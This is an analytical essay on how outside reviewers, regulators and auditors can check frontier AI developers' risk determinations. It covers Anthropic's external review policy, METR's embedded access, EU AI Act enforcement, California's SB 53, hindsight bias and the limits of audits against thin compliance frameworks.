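Under Anthropic's policy, an external reviewer assesses the reasoning, the level of risk and the redactions, and can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated the review. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review and their managers can't have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose income and reputation don't depend entirely on companies like itself.

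But outside the narrow case described earlier, Anthropic has to get such a review only if the Trust requests one. The Trust has been able to request reviews since April, and thezvi points out that it did not request one for the August report.

Timing is another weakness. The board and the Trust receive a Risk Report only after Anthropic's executives have approved it. The company then has another week to give the report to the external reviewer, and it asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic hopes eventually to have external reviews finished before the board and the Trust see the report, but it has not promised this.

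METR investigated the Hugging Face attack but didn't ask whether OpenAI should have determined that its research model was Critical. Its silence on that question is therefore not evidence in OpenAI's favor.

OpenAI's handling of outside work on the incident also raised doubts. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, relaying Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the attack and removed non-public information. The researchers said the report kept their main conclusions. That is partly reassuring, but emphasis matters in a document that most people will skim or only hear about.

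### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence".

According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible with some evaluators.

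A week later, Anthropic announced that METR had started. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may criticise these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

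This is much better than the arrangement for METR's review of the February report, which gave Anthropic a general right to veto publication because the two organisations were still trying out the process. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything. But when a developer has a veto, readers see only the reviews it allows, so every favourable review is less informative, even if the developer never uses the veto.

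METR's new access is also unusual. Anthropic plans three levels of it, and evaluators at the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report on those terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names Accenture as an evaluator, and CNA says all the partnerships except METR's are at an early stage. When "independent evaluators" are said to have approved a model, it helps to know which level of access they had.

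### Public authorities and auditors

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it can demand documents from a developer. If the documents do not show whether the developer complied, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

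The Commission can therefore test whether a judgment was correct, as well as whether the developer followed its procedure. It can also impose much larger fines than California can, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. But the Commission would have to rely on the same immature tests as everyone else, and its authority over models that a company uses only internally is less clear.

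Other reviews are further off or less definite. Illinois won't require audits until 2028, too late to help with any dispute from 2026. If the auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, their audits won't cover outcomes, and neither does the yearly compliance review in Anthropic's policy.

In the White House accord of September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. РБК-Україна reports that the accord contains no clear instructions for how these reviews should work. Without such instructions, a company could meet the pledge with either a thorough inspection or a brief check of its paperwork.

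In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes stronger legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the proposal would also let regulators block a model's release or training if they considered the risk unacceptable. This would give an outside body the final decision, which no current framework does.

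### Judging with hindsight

Developers can fairly object that any judgment looks worse after something has gone wrong. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and a reviewer reading old test results after a disaster will notice the warnings more than the reassurances.

Reviewing only the failures is unfair to careful developers and misses most careless determinations. Suppose developers make 100 determinations, 80 carefully and 20 carelessly, and 5% of the careful ones and 25% of the careless ones turn out to be wrong. Four of the nine mistakes would come from careful work, so a reviewer who treated every mistake as misconduct would be wrong almost half the time. And 15 of the 20 careless determinations would never be reviewed, because they happened to be right.

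The remedy is to choose some cases at random and give reviewers the record as it stood on the day of the decision, preferably without telling them what happened next. METR did something similar when it asked separately whether Anthropic's evidence was adequate and whether the risk was low, and used months of later experience to answer only the second question.

Anthropic's policy is less careful on this point. It commits the company to discussing whether past decisions still appear reasonable given what it has learned since, which combines the question of whether a decision was right with the question of whether it was reasonable. New information can show that a decision was wrong, but the decision was unreasonable only if the developer had, or should have had, that information at the time.

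After finding the gap in its classifiers, Anthropic changed its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", according to TNW. This corrects the estimate but doesn't settle whether the original was reasonable. But Anthropic also wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Failing to consider a whole route to the models looks more like a fault in the original assessment than bad luck, though a reviewer would want to know whether a competent assessor would have thought of it.

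### Harm that a review cannot undo

Another objection is that review comes too late. If a developer wrongly clears a model and someone uses it to start a pandemic, a finding that the judgment was unreasonable won't reverse the deaths. This objection is decisive against relying on later review alone for the worst risks, which also need a precautionary default.

Even a fast review can lag behind the developer. METR began its official review of the February report on 6 March and published the review on 8 May, when Opus 4.6 had been on sale for about three months. METR also warned readers that its conclusions did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had developed by then.

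Review can still improve the next decision. METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people, word the questions neutrally, and add an answer option for probabilities below 1%. If Anthropic ignored that advice and relied on the same survey for a more dangerous model, its judgment would be much harder to call reasonable.

A review may also deter a developer if the consequences are serious enough. Gallagher argues that SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million does little to change the behaviour of companies as large as Anthropic. When she wrote, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. Bad publicity, or the loss of a large customer, would probably cost it more than the fine.

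### Evidence that the developer controls

A reviewer can only assess the evidence it gets, and the developer usually decides which evidence to provide. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which makes their work less rigorous. They note that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Developers' own promises are also hard to test when they use that word.

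The developer may not know what it has failed to hand over. An outsider who reviewed Anthropic's argument about biological weapons in February could have asked excellent questions and still missed the unfiltered platforms, because the report didn't mention them. Anthropic said in August that their discovery made it more likely that there were other, similar problems it did not know about. A team with access to the company's internal systems has a better chance of finding such problems than someone who reads only the company's argument.

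Even METR's embedded team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. There are good reasons for each exclusion, but privilege could become a problem if a company routinely had lawyers present when it made its determinations. Reviewers might then be unable to read the discussion that would show whether the judgment was sincere. An evaluator trying to establish whether AI has doubled the rate of progress may also need technical details that a company regards as its most valuable secrets.

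Reviewers also depend on developers' goodwill. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it access to their models and free use of them, which it also needs for its other research. A developer could respond to a harsh review by choosing another reviewer next time. РБК-Україна reports that more than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for broad access and for protection against retaliation by the companies. There is no evidence that METR softened its findings, and its criticism of the February report suggests that it didn't. But the public shouldn't have to rely on one organisation's willingness to criticise the companies it studies.

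Reviewers can deal with redactions by stating whether the missing information affected their conclusions. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, it had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers therefore don't have to guess whether the redactions matter, though they still have to trust METR.

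### Audits against an empty standard

The last objection is that an honest, well-informed auditor can find full compliance with rules that require very little. The Midas Project makes this criticism of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company published to satisfy SB 53 just before the law took effect.

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, calls the compliance framework (FCF) significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. She writes that it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Nathan Calvin has made a similar complaint. Gallagher concludes that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed the framework would probably say yes, "because the FCF was designed to be easy to pass".

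The voluntary policy contains more promises that an auditor could find Anthropic had broken. Anthropic must maintain its ASL-3 protections and cover in its Risk Reports any model that it uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If it determines that an internal model poses much greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. But California could not penalise Anthropic solely for breaking one of these promises, because the policy is not the company's legal framework.

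Anthropic has a reasonable explanation for keeping two documents. In version 3.0 of the policy, it wrote that it wanted to concentrate on the measures it considers most important, not cover every legal obligation. A more general argument for separate documents is that if a company had to make its most ambitious policy legally binding, its lawyers would probably make it less ambitious. The public might then lose the detailed promises and gain little from the binding ones.

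However, this argument doesn't explain why the binding document contains so little, if Gallagher and Calvin describe it correctly. Anthropic could have copied into it the promises it was already confident of keeping, such as the ASL-3 protections. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Forlini that under SB 53 "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". He was talking about OpenAI, but the same freedom let Anthropic decide which of its promises the state could enforce.

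The objection is strongest against audits of compliance, which can be no better than the rules the auditor applies. It is weaker against a reviewer who can question the judgment itself. METR could criticise the February report without a demanding framework because it asked whether Anthropic's evidence supported a claim Anthropic had made. SB 53's rule on false statements works similarly. But a developer can avoid both kinds of scrutiny by claiming less, for example by publishing test results without drawing a conclusion about overall risk. A law that relied on such scrutiny would therefore also have to require developers to state, for each model, whether it has crossed each threshold and why.
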